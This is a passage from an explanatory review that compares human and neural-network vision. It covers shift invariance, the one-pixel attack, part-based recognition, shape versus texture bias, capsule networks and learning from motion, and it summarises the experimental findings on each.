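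These rates are not comparable with the success rates of the one-pixel attack, because Azulay and Weiss made a single change to each picture without searching for one that would fool the network. Some of the failures, however, occurred where two labels had nearly equal probability. In the second version of ResNet50, the probability of the original label changed by an average of only 4 percentage points under cropping and about 9 under embedding, though in some pictures it fell sharply after a shift of one pixel. The networks also date from the mid-2010s and were trained only on ImageNet, so the rates are weak evidence about later models trained on far more data.

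The gap between cropping and embedding is surprising because the networks had trained on randomly placed crops and should have learned to ignore a shift. Azulay and Weiss argue that they learned this only for pictures like those in the training set. Photographers tend to place their subject in the middle and fill the frame with it. In almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, the dog's face is in close-up at the centre. A network can therefore eliminate its training errors without learning to ignore a shift when the terrier is small and in a corner.

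Two tests support this explanation. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged the embedded photograph to nearly the network's input size, the share of changed labels fell from about 30% to about 10%. They also measured how closely each test picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. Under the cropping protocol, the label almost never changed for the most typical pictures but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that an ordinary network's tolerance to size carried over poorly from digits to Korean letters.

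### Blurring inside the network

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before subsampling it, and Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added this step to several standard networks. Max pooling, for example, takes the maximum at every position and then keeps every second result. Zhang gives the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over pairs turns it into 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a shift of one pixel the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur between the two steps, the result is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it, which are much closer.

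Zhang measured consistency, the probability that a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted copies of a picture. On ImageNet, blurring raised the consistency of ResNet50 by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the strength of the blur. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which was unexpected because it discards detail. Consistency rose more on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. A VGG network that had never trained on shifted pictures went from 88.1% consistency to 98.1% with the strongest blur. When the network had trained on shifted pictures, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy fell slightly.

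Azulay and Weiss then ran their own tests on Zhang's ImageNet networks and found only a small improvement. A one-pixel shift still changed the label of about 15% of embedded photographs, and of up to 20% of the least typical pictures under the cropping protocol. They attribute these failures to the non-linear steps between the convolutions. In the last row of the table above, the blur had made the two sums equal, but the subtraction and the cut-off at zero made them different again, because one value of 0.5 exceeds the threshold and two values of 0.25 do not. A non-linear step can create new fine detail, which the next subsampling then distorts. Azulay and Weiss show that this can happen even after a perfect blur. Whether it does depends on the filters and thresholds the network has learned, so blurring makes failures less likely but does not rule them out.

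Chaman and Dokmanić proposed a different method, adaptive polyphase sampling, in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020). A layer with a stride of two can keep either the even or the odd positions in a row. Adaptive polyphase sampling chooses between the two sets based on their values, for example by keeping the set with the larger values. In the table's example, the layer would keep the even positions when the part is at an even position and the odd positions when it is at an odd one, so the sum would be 1 both times. This works for shifts by whole pixels. However, when a camera moves, the object usually shifts by some fraction of a pixel, which changes the values as well as their positions.

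Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, handled fractional shifts by replacing the non-linear steps. The usual functions bend sharply or in a complicated way and can create arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite resolution is high enough to represent them all. A polynomial creates only a limited range of new frequencies. Squaring a wave, for example, at most doubles its frequency, since cos²(x) = ½ + ½cos(2x). The network therefore doubles the resolution of the feature map, applies a polynomial with a squared term, removes frequencies too high for the original resolution, and shrinks the map again. Its subsampling and normalisation steps are also free of aliasing. The network is provably invariant to shifts of any size, including fractions of a pixel.

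They compared three versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, on ImageNet. The last column of their results counts only the pictures that the network labelled correctly after every shift tested, in half-pixel steps up to 31.5 pixels.

| Version of ConvNeXt | Accuracy without shifts | Same label after a random whole-pixel shift | Same label after a random half-pixel shift | Correct after every shift in the set |
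|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 73.7% |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 82.1% | almost 100% | 93.2% | 79.7% |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 100% | 100% | 81.0% |

The alias-free network lost about one percentage point of accuracy on unshifted pictures. It took 418 hours to train instead of 84 and more than six times as long to process each picture. Michaeli and colleagues expect that more efficient code would shorten the training.

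The guarantee covers only circular shifts, in which pixels that leave the picture on one side return on the other. A real camera movement brings new parts of the scene into view, and no network can be guaranteed to ignore those. In a test that imitated such a movement with shifts of up to 10 pixels, the alias-free network still outperformed the ordinary one by 2.9 points. The guarantee also does not cover changes of size.

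A further test supports Azulay and Weiss's account of what networks learn from shifted training pictures. Michaeli and colleagues degraded photographs with noise, blur and other distortions, then shifted them by fractions of a pixel. As the distortions became more severe, the share of accuracy that the other two networks lost to the shifts rose from 5% to as much as 23%. The alias-free network lost none to the shifts at any level of distortion. Unlike learned tolerance, tolerance built into the architecture does not weaken as pictures become less like the training set.

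### The dispute over position

Blything, Biscione and Bowers (2020) reject Han and colleagues' claim that people have limited tolerance to position in *A case for robust translation tolerance in humans and CNNs*, a commentary on the experiment. They point out that Han and colleagues compared two letters at the centre of gaze with pairs in which at least one letter was off to the side. Vision is less sharp away from the centre, so people might fail because they cannot make out the letter rather than because it has moved. A fairer test compares two letters shown at the same place off to one side with two letters shown equally far out on opposite sides. The letters are then equally blurred, and only the displacement differs.

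Han and colleagues ran both conditions and found similar accuracy. For 2-degree letters, this held when the letter moved 14 degrees, from 7 degrees on one side to 7 degrees on the other. Blything and colleagues conclude that people's tolerance to position is nearly complete, within the limits of what they can see.

Han and colleagues had considered this objection in their original paper. Native Koreans scored above 0.85 at the furthest positions where the other participants were tested, so the letters were evidently legible there. Blything and colleagues answer that Koreans have had years of practice with blurred letters at the edge of vision, for instance while reading, and that someone without this practice may be unable to make out the same letter. Their comparison uses the same data as Han and colleagues' original one and isolates the effect of displacement better, but it doesn't explain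 why people did worse when the first letter was the one off to the side. The commentary suggests that a blurred, unfamiliar letter is hard to hold in memory for two seconds.

In *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation*, Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2020) from the Bristol group taught 70 people to sort 24 unfamiliar three-dimensional objects into two categories. The objects came in pairs with similar parts in different arrangements, so people could not rely on a single detail. The researchers used an eye tracker to hide the object whenever the participant looked away from the centre of the screen. People who had learned the objects at the centre sorted 80 to 82% of them correctly at 9 degrees to the side when each appeared for a tenth of a second, compared with 93 to 97% at the centre. Two other groups learned the objects 9 degrees to one side and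 were tested 9 degrees to the other, a displacement of 18 degrees. They scored 84% and 89%, where guessing would have given 50%.

In these results, tolerance to position was strong but not always complete. In the second of those groups, accuracy was 97% at the trained position and 89% on the opposite side, although vision is equally sharp at both. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount in another experiment, from 93% to 85%, and barely dropped in a third.

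### Whether networks can learn the tolerance

If people tolerate large displacements, they behave more like an ordinary convolutional network than Han and colleagues thought, because the ordinary network in Han and colleagues' simulations also recognised letters far from the centre. But unlike people's accuracy, that network's accuracy did not fall towards the edge of the picture. In their commentary, Blything and colleagues produced this decline by adding specks of noise, denser towards the edge, to stand in for blurred vision. They trained a VGG16 network on digits at many positions, and then on Korean letters at one position. It recognised the letters almost as well on the opposite side, except where the noise hid them.

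For large shifts, training seems to matter more than architecture. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained several small networks on handwritten digits that were either centred or randomly shifted. A network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, tolerated shifts better than a network with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. This result alone could reflect example-based invariance, since the test used the same ten digits as the training.

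Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained seven convolutional networks on new objects that always appeared at the left edge of a black background, then tested them with the same objects everywhere else. Without earlier training, most networks failed when the objects moved a short distance, and only DenseNet-121 did well on most sets of objects. All seven did better at the new positions if they had first been trained on ImageNet, even though the new objects looked nothing like ImageNet photographs. Zhang's anti-aliasing, used in one VGG network, helped slightly, but training on ImageNet helped that network far more.

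Further training could also weaken the learned tolerance. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on three-dimensional objects at every position until they were at least 95% accurate, and then trained them further with the objects at only one position. When the objects again appeared at every position, accuracy was about 80%. They suggest that the second round of training partly overwrote what the networks had learned in the first.

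These findings are compatible with those of Azulay and Weiss, because the two groups measured different things. Biscione and Bowers tested whether a network could still pick the right one of ten objects after a large displacement, on average over many positions. Azulay and Weiss tested whether a single-pixel shift changed the label of an ordinary photograph, with 1,000 labels to choose from. A network can be right at most positions and still change its answer between two neighbouring ones. Training can evidently make a network tolerate large displacements on average, but none of the training tested here guaranteed that its answer would stay the same after a one-pixel shift.

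The Bristol results also weaken Han and colleagues' argument about size, although the commentary does not dispute their finding that people recognise new letters at new sizes. Biscione and Bowers found that tolerance to position carried over from complex training sets to simple new objects, but often not from simple sets to complex objects. Networks that had learned from shifted digits did poorly with shifted clothes or three-dimensional objects. Han and colleagues trained their ordinary network only on digits, so it may have struggled with resized Korean letters because of this narrow training rather than because it lacked scale channels. The comparison would be fairer if the network were first trained on a large and varied collection of photographs. Han and colleagues' own definition of intrinsic invariance allows for this kind of learning.

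### From tolerating shifts to resisting attacks

Tolerance to shifts does not by itself protect a network from the one-pixel attack. Suppose one altered pixel makes an exactly shift-invariant network mislabel a picture. If the whole picture shifts, the altered pixel shifts with it, and the network must give the same wrong label. The proof for the alias-free network therefore does not cover changes to the picture itself.

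Blurring could still help indirectly, because a single odd pixel is the finest detail a picture can have and a blur spreads it out. Zhang found some support for this in tests on photographs degraded by noise, blur, simulated weather and other distortions. Anti-aliasing reduced ResNet50's error rate from 60.6% to 58.1%, with larger gains for fine-grained distortions such as noise. But this noise was random, whereas an attacker can search for the pixel that does the most damage.

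In 2020 Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues in Poggio's group tested whether an eye-like input protects a network from attack, in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*. They built two networks. The first sampled the picture densely around a fixation point and sparsely further away, like the retina. The second took four crops, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and resized them all to 40 by 40 pixels. Each crop had its own filters, unlike in Han and colleagues' model. Both networks processed the picture from five fixation points and averaged the scores.

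This may weaken a one-pixel attack. When the widest crop shrinks from 240 pixels to 40, each new value combines a region of about 6 by 6 old pixels. If that value were a plain average, one altered pixel would contribute only a thirty-sixth of it. However, the narrowest crop keeps its full resolution, so an altered pixel near a fixation point would still reach that part of the network without being averaged with its neighbors.

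Vuyyuru and colleagues mainly used attacks that change every pixel slightly, in several rounds, while keeping each change below a limit. With a limit of up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five of the 255 brightness levels, the two networks were up to about 30 percentage points more accurate than the better of two ordinary ones. The gain varied widely with the attack and the pictures, and in some tests there was almost none. The retina-like network lost no accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures, scoring 62.9% against 61.3% for an ordinary network that also combined several views. The network with four crops scored only 56.3%.

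Vuyyuru and colleagues also found that simple blurring helped only a little. Reducing the picture's resolution evenly and then enlarging it again made the network slightly easier to fool, so the benefit of the retina-like input came from its unevenness. They suggest that uneven sampling pushes a network to rely on larger features, which small changes disturb less.

The protection disappeared against stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, attacks with a limit of 0.05 reduced the accuracy of both networks to almost zero. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to fool it, protected better on the same pictures.

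The main experiments did not include a one-pixel attack. Of the limits they placed on attacks, the closest to a one-pixel attack was a limit on the L1 size of the change, which is the sum of the changes to all pixels, because it allows an attacker to concentrate the change in a few pixels. The gains were smallest under this limit, so it is doubtful that an eye-like input would help much against a single pixel that changes by half the brightness range.

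Vuyyuru and colleagues do not claim that these mechanisms explain all of human robustness. After a preliminary look at the altered pictures, they suspected that the mechanisms stop protecting at about the point where people begin to notice the changes. They suggest that people handle larger changes through a separate mechanism, something like an anomaly detector. That second mechanism, which neither of their networks includes, would handle a speck that someone can see in an enlarged CIFAR-10 picture.

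## The view that people recognise parts and their arrangement

A second explanation of why a one-pixel change does not fool people is that they identify an object by its parts and their arrangement, so a speck that belongs to no part makes no difference. A person who sees a bright speck on an enlarged picture of a dog can still make out a head, four legs and a tail, each in its usual place. On this view, a convolutional classifier adds up local evidence wherever it occurs in the picture. If the speck triggers a strong response for "frog", that response counts towards "frog", even though nothing else in the picture fits a frog.

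### Recognition by components

The psychologist Irving Biederman proposed the best-known version of this idea in *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987). In his account, the visual system first extracts the edges of an object, which gives something like a line drawing. It divides the drawing where the outline turns sharply inwards, as it does between a cup and its handle. It then matches each piece to one of about 36 simple solids, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones, which Biederman called geons. It identifies each geon by properties of its edges that stay the same from almost any viewpoint, such as whether they are straight or curved and whether they are parallel. Finally, it compares the arrangement of geons with arrangements in memory. For example, it recognises a cylinder as a cup if there is an arc on its side, and as a pail if the arc is on top.

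Biederman's arithmetic suggests why minor damage should rarely turn one object into another. He counted 57.6 ways for two geons to be related, based on their relative size, which is above the other, and how they join. (The number isn't whole because he assumed that "above" and "below" apply to only 80% of objects.) That gives 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 74,600, possible objects with two geons, and a third geon raises the total to 154 million. He generously estimated that a person knows 30,000 types of object, or about one in 5,000 of the possible arrangements. If the known objects are spread fairly evenly among the possible ones, most have no close neighbour, and changing one part usually produces an odd version of the same object, not a different one. By contrast, for every picture they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a barely visible change that made their networks label it wrongly.

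His experiments tested how much of an object people need to see to recognise it. In one, 48 participants named line drawings that appeared for a tenth of a second. Some drawings lacked most of their parts, such as an airplane reduced from nine components to a fuselage and two wings. When complex objects had only three or four components, participants were almost 90% accurate. In other experiments, people named simple line drawings about as quickly and accurately as full-colour photographs, which suggests that colour and texture add little when the edges are clear.

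Biederman and his colleagues also erased pieces of the outline in two ways. When they left gaps in the middle of lines, people could fill them in and find the parts. When they cut the lines at the joints between parts, so that the remaining lines seemed to run on from one part into the next, the median error rate was 100%, and for most objects even five seconds of viewing did not help. In a follow-up without such misleading joins, they removed up to 65% of the outline, and error rates still fell below 10% when the drawing stayed on screen for three quarters of a second. Recognition depended less on how much of the drawing was missing than on whether people could still find the parts.

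These results support the idea that people recognise objects by their parts more than the specific claim that those parts are geons. Biederman acknowledged that no experiment had tested his particular set of geons, or even whether the number of components is limited. Geons also don't explain well how people easily tell apart objects such as an apple and a pear, which lack distinct corners and joints. Biederman limited the theory to the first recognition of isolated objects with definite boundaries, and he supposed that people identify sand or water by colour and texture.

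### Shape against texture

In most photographs, an object's shape and its surface texture would lead to the same label, so you can't tell from a correct answer which one a network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two using style transfer, an image-editing method, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Each of their 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that four standard networks had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories.

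Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape when shape and texture disagree. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither shape nor texture. Such answers were common for both people and networks because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

The networks behave this way partly because they can do well on ImageNet without learning how parts fit together. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which no unit receives information from a region wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A BagNet can't relate a dog's head to its legs, because no unit covers both. Yet the BagNet limited to regions of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the correct label among its five most probable 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A BagNet does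 little more than add up local evidence, which is how all convolutional classifiers work according to the parts view.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found a less clear pattern. They filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, for example a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five pictures, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. It gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of 20 animals. With plain black silhouettes, VGG-19 put the correct label among its top five for 20 of 40. With outline drawings, it did so for only 2 of 40, and "envelope" was its first or second choice for 14 of the drawings, perhaps because a photographed envelope is also white with thin dark lines.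 People named the outlines easily, as expected from Biederman's results.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that Geirhos and colleagues' pictures skewed the comparison between people and networks. The "texture" often included recognisable bits of shape, such as parts of a chair. It covered the background as well as the object, so a network that sums evidence over the whole picture had more texture than shape to sum. The participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have made them more likely to choose the shape. The last two flaws would make people and networks look more different than they are. The first suggests that some of the apparent texture bias was a reliance on small pieces of shape.

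### Rearranging the parts

A more direct test of arrangement keeps the pieces of an object and changes where they are. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same line of research, Baker and colleagues took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and scrambled the positions of the parts while preserving many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the team altered the edges locally and kept the overall outline, the networks failed and people had no difficulty.

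Scrambling leaves an obviously broken figure, which might disrupt people's recognition for reasons other than shape. Nicholas Baker and James Elder used a subtler change in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022). They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped one half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear's legs then point one way and its head the other, but nearly every stretch of outline survives. This made people less accurate but had little effect on the networks. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this test. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

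The contrast between people and networks is weaker with photographs. Burgert and colleagues showed 20 people photographs from 16 categories for a fifth of a second each. They smoothed away the texture in some photographs, and cut others into a grid of squares and shuffled them. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals. The CLIP model is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with their captions.

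| | People | ResNet50, basic training | ResNet50, modern training | CLIP vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| 9 pieces shuffled | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| 36 pieces shuffled | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |

People's accuracy barely fell when Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into nine pieces and shuffled them, which is a problem for a theory in which arrangement is central. But each piece was about 75 pixels wide, large enough to contain a whole head or wheel, and one such part is often enough to choose among 16 categories. The photographs were also probably easy, because a ResNet50 had classified them with high confidence. Scrambling reduced people's accuracy far more with Baker and colleagues' silhouettes, which have no colour or internal detail. People seem to depend on arrangement mainly when they can't identify an object from its parts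 alone.

The shuffling results also make it harder to explain why a speck does not fool people. If one part can be enough for recognition, the visual system must avoid treating the speck as a part. In Biederman's theory, recognising a geon requires several edges in a particular relation to one another, which an isolated speck does not supply. The basic ResNet50's steep drop with 36 pieces suggests that it relies on much smaller features, which a single pixel could more easily resemble or disrupt.

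### Minimal images

People's recognition can also fail abruptly after a small change. Shimon Ullman, Liav Assif, Ethan Fetaya and Daniel Harari demonstrated this in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (2016). They started with a picture that most people could name and made five slightly reduced versions, four by cropping it towards a corner and one by lowering its resolution. If most people could still name one of these, they reduced it again in the same five ways, until they had a picture that more than half of people recognised but whose five reduced versions were each recognised by less than half. They called this a minimal recognisable configuration, or minimal image. Anyone who has seen a fuller version of a picture recognises the reduced one more easily, so each person could see only one picture from each series, and the study needed about 14,000 online participants.

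The share of people who named the object fell abruptly at this boundary, by an average of 71 percentage points between a minimal image and its reduced versions, although the two often looked nearly the same. For the computer models Ullman and colleagues tested, which included a convolutional network, the average drop was 14 points. People who recognised a minimal image could usually also point out its internal parts, such as the tie and collar in a fragment of a man in a suit. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people used specific features and the relations among them, and that recognition failed when the crop removed one they needed.

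The gap between 71 and 14 points was measured on pictures that were minimal for people, so networks may still have such boundaries elsewhere. Christina Funke, Judy Borowski and colleagues ran the same kind of search on a network in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021). On the fragments that were minimal for the network, its recognition dropped at least as sharply as people's had on the fragments that were minimal for them.

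Both systems therefore have thresholds, but the human failures differ from those the one-pixel attack causes. A crop removes information from a picture that barely had enough, whereas the attack leaves nearly all of a complete picture intact. People also tend to respond differently when they fail. In Biederman's experiment with misleading gaps, participants mostly said they did not know and rarely named a wrong object. The parts view does predict that changing one pixel could stop a person from recognising a picture in special cases, such as a tiny picture of a face in which a single dark pixel serves as an eye.

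### Capsule networks

The deep learning researcher Geoffrey Hinton tried to build a network that represents parts and their arrangement. He objected to pooling, which makes a network tolerant of movement by discarding the exact positions of features, because the network needs those positions to check whether the parts fit together. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton published a working alternative in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017).

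A capsule is a small group of units that represents one part or one whole object. It outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector's length, which is always below 1, represents the probability that the part or object is present. Its direction represents the pose, meaning position, size, orientation and similar properties. The network uses each part's pose to predict the pose of the whole it might belong to, and detects the whole when several predictions agree.

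Suppose the whole is a face whose pose is only the position of its centre. The network has learned that a left eye is 2 units to the left of the centre and 2 above it, a right eye is 2 to the right and 2 above, and a mouth is 3 below. The picture contains these parts and a speck that a detector wrongly labels as another left eye.

| Detected part | Position | Predicted centre | Distance from first average | New weight |
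|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | (8, 12) | (10, 10) | 2.7 | 33.3% |
| Right eye | (12, 12) | (10, 10) | 2.7 | 33.3% |
| Mouth | (10, 7) | (10, 10) | 2.7 | 33.3% |
| Speck | (15, 4) | (17, 2) | 8.0 | 0.2% |

At first all four predictions have equal weight, and the speck pulls their average away from the true centre, to (11.75, 8). The network then reduces the weight of predictions far from the average. If each weight is proportional to e raised to minus the distance, one round cuts the speck's share of the weight from 25% to 0.2% and moves the average to (10.01, 9.99). The speck then has almost no effect on the face. It could still support another object, but only if other parts made predictions that agreed with the speck's. A classifier that only added up evidence would not check for this agreement, so if each real part contributed 1 to "face" and the speck contributed 4 to "frog", it would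 answer "frog".

In the full published method, each part divides its output among several possible wholes and shifts more of it to those where its prediction agrees with the other parts' predictions. The limit on a vector's length prevents one very strong response from outvoting three ordinary ones. But the capsules receive their input from ordinary convolutional layers, so an altered pixel could disturb the detection of a real part before any voting begins.

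Capsule networks did well on small, clean pictures. On handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with about four times as many parameters. They also trained both kinds of network on undistorted digits and tested them on digits slightly rotated, stretched or otherwise distorted. The capsule network classified 79% of these correctly and the convolutional network 66%. On photographs of toys taken from different angles, a revised version by Hinton, Sabour and Frosst in 2018 made 45% fewer errors than the best earlier method.

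On more varied pictures, the advantage disappeared. A combination of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, when the best convolutional networks were already below 4%. Sabour and colleagues suggested that a capsule network tends to account for everything in a picture, and that the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 vary too much for a network of reasonable size. The repeated rounds of voting also made capsules slow.

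Later studies questioned whether capsules worked as intended. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021), Jindong Gu, Volker Tresp and Han Hu added and removed individual components of capsule networks. They found that the voting procedure could make a network less robust to distortions such as rotation, and that an ordinary network with some of the other components did better than the capsule network. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for the promised hierarchy of parts and wholes inside trained capsule networks and did not find it. Many capsules had stopped contributing during training. The failure of capsules is weak evidence against the parts view of human vision, since these networks may never have represented parts and wholes as the theory requires.

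Hinton set out his next proposal, GLOM, in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), stressing that it was a design and not a working system. He noted that a capsule network must reserve capsules for particular parts in advance, although every picture contains different ones. GLOM instead gives every location in the picture a stack of about five vectors, which describe what is there at increasing scales, for example a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. The network repeatedly updates each vector using its previous value, predictions from the levels above and below, and an average of the vectors at the same level in other locations, weighted towards those already similar to it. Locations on the same nose should gradually settle on the same nose vector, and all locations on the face on the same face vector. These islands of agreement would mark out the parts and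 wholes. A speck might begin with an unusual vector, but predictions from the face level and averaging with its neighbours would pull it towards theirs.

### Whether recent models represent arrangement

GLOM's averaging of similar vectors comes from transformers, and some ordinary transformers now appear to have learned about arrangement without any explicit parts. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models with picture puzzles they call object anagrams. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a model can't tell them apart from local evidence alone. A model got credit for a pair only if it named both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, a model that guessed would get one pair in 81 right on average, or about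 1.2%.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7% on the 72 pairs, and the three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. The BagNets' low scores suggest that a model can't do well on the test just by using the seams where pieces meet. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match pictures with text, scored 77.8%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. The mid-sized version of DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, scored 61.1%. The best models came close to the human score.

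Doshi and colleagues then examined how DINOv2 did this by restricting which patches could exchange information. When each patch could use information only from patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply, especially when the restriction was in the middle layers. When it could use information only from patches further away, the score barely changed, so the model evidently relies on relations between distant patches. In line with this, *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) reports that training a transformer to relate patches within the same object improves its representation of overall shape.

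Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, reached a more negative conclusion using tests drawn from experimental psychology. One test moves a part of a simple object in two ways. In the first, the part changes position but keeps its relation to the rest, as when a knob on top of a block slides along it. In the second, the relation changes, as when the knob moves to the side. People notice the second change much more readily. Biscione and colleagues compared the activity inside 15 models before and after each change and did not find this human pattern. The models were also much less accurate than people, who scored over 90%, at recognising altered drawings that can be identified only by shape.

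The two results are compatible. The 15 models came from different families from DINOv2 and SigLIP, though some had also trained on captioned pictures. The tests also measure different abilities. A model that has learned what a whole wolf and a whole elephant look like can name both animals in an anagram without representing any relation, such as "above" or "beside", that it could apply to a new object. Doshi and colleagues say that their test does not examine how models combine parts. The test therefore shows that some recent models are sensitive to arrangement, but not that they recognise objects as Biederman proposed.

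### Shape bias without parts

Geirhos and colleagues had already shown that a network can learn to rely on shape without any built-in parts. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. It was also more robust to noise, changes of contrast and most other distortions, though not to blur. This seemed to show that relying on shape makes a network more robust. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on the ordinary photographs reached 76.7%.

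Later work distinguished shape bias from robustness. Burgert and colleagues cite one study in which training on repainted pictures may have improved robustness independently of shape bias, and another in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a model handled new kinds of pictures. Shape bias can also rise for reasons that have little to do with shape, because it is a ratio that goes up when a network gets worse at using texture. By removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test pictures, Doshi and colleagues raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs had, without changing the networks.

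The anagram test shows the same separation. Training on repainted photographs greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 models, the anagram score correlated more closely than shape bias did with robustness to random noise (0.81 versus 0.62) and with reliance on the object over its background. The models also differ in size and training data, so these correlations do not show that sensitivity to arrangement causes the robustness.

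Adversarial training, which makes networks harder to fool with small chosen changes, poses a further problem for the parts view. Doshi and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training increased shape bias but did not change the anagram score. A network can therefore gain some resistance to attack without becoming better at recognising arrangements. It is still unknown whether sensitivity to arrangement makes models such as SigLIP and DINOv2 resistant to a one-pixel attack. Doshi and colleagues tested their models on random noise, but not on changes that an attacker had searched for.

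## The view that people learn robust vision from moving scenes

According to this view, people learn to see by watching things move rather than by studying separate, labelled photographs. When a dog crosses a room, its image on the retina changes in size, position and lighting, but it is still the same dog. A visual system that gives successive views similar descriptions can learn to tolerate such changes without anyone naming the dog. Learning this way would also protect people from stray pixels, because objects persist while glints, specks and flicker come and go, and the system gives little weight to whatever doesn't persist. A classifier trained on ImageNet's separate photographs has no successive views to learn from.

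If people learn tolerance from moving scenes, an experimenter should be able to weaken it by changing the order of views. A few hours of this altered experience should have no effect if tolerance is hard-wired.

### Features that change slowly

Peter Földiák turned the idea into a learning rule in 1991. In the simplest rules for neural networks, a connection gets stronger when its input and the receiving unit are active at the same moment. Földiák replaced the unit's current activity with a trace, which is a running average of its recent activity:

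new trace = (1 − δ) × old trace + δ × current activity

change in connection = α × trace × (input − connection)

Here δ sets how quickly the trace fades, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose δ is 0.2 and a unit has been responding with a steady activity of 1 to a vertical line on the left of the picture. The line then moves to the right, and the unit's activity drops to 0. Its trace is still 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three. During those steps, the unit strengthens its connections to the inputs that respond to the line's new position. After many such movements, it responds to a vertical line in either place.

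Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski restated the aim as an optimisation problem in *Slow feature analysis* (2002). If y(t) is the value of a feature in frame t of a video, the task is to minimise

average of (y(t + 1) − y(t))²

while keeping the average of y at 0 and the average of y² at 1. Without these two conditions, the best feature would be a constant, which never changes but carries no information. Each further feature must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so that it adds something new.

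For example, an eight-frame video might play in a loop, with a dog in the first four frames and a cat in the last four. One feature is 1 for the dog and −1 for the cat. Another follows a flickering light. Both features, and the mixture in the last row, have an average of 0 and an average square of 1.

| | Values in frames 1 to 8 | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow feature | 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 |
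| Flickering feature | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 |
| 0.8 × slow + 0.6 × flickering | 1.4, 0.2, 1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4, −0.2, −1.4 | 2.08 |

The slow feature changes only twice in each loop, by 2 each time, so its score is (4 + 4)/8 = 1. The flickering feature changes by 2 at every step, so its score is 4. Any mixture a × slow + b × flickering with a² + b² = 1 has a score of a² + 4b², which is lowest when b is 0. The learner therefore keeps the feature that separates the animals and ignores the light, without any labelled frames.

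The advantage grows with longer scenes. If each animal stays for 100 frames, the slow feature's score falls to 0.04. A feature that responds only to a speck in one of the 200 frames scores about 2 once it is rescaled to meet the same two conditions.

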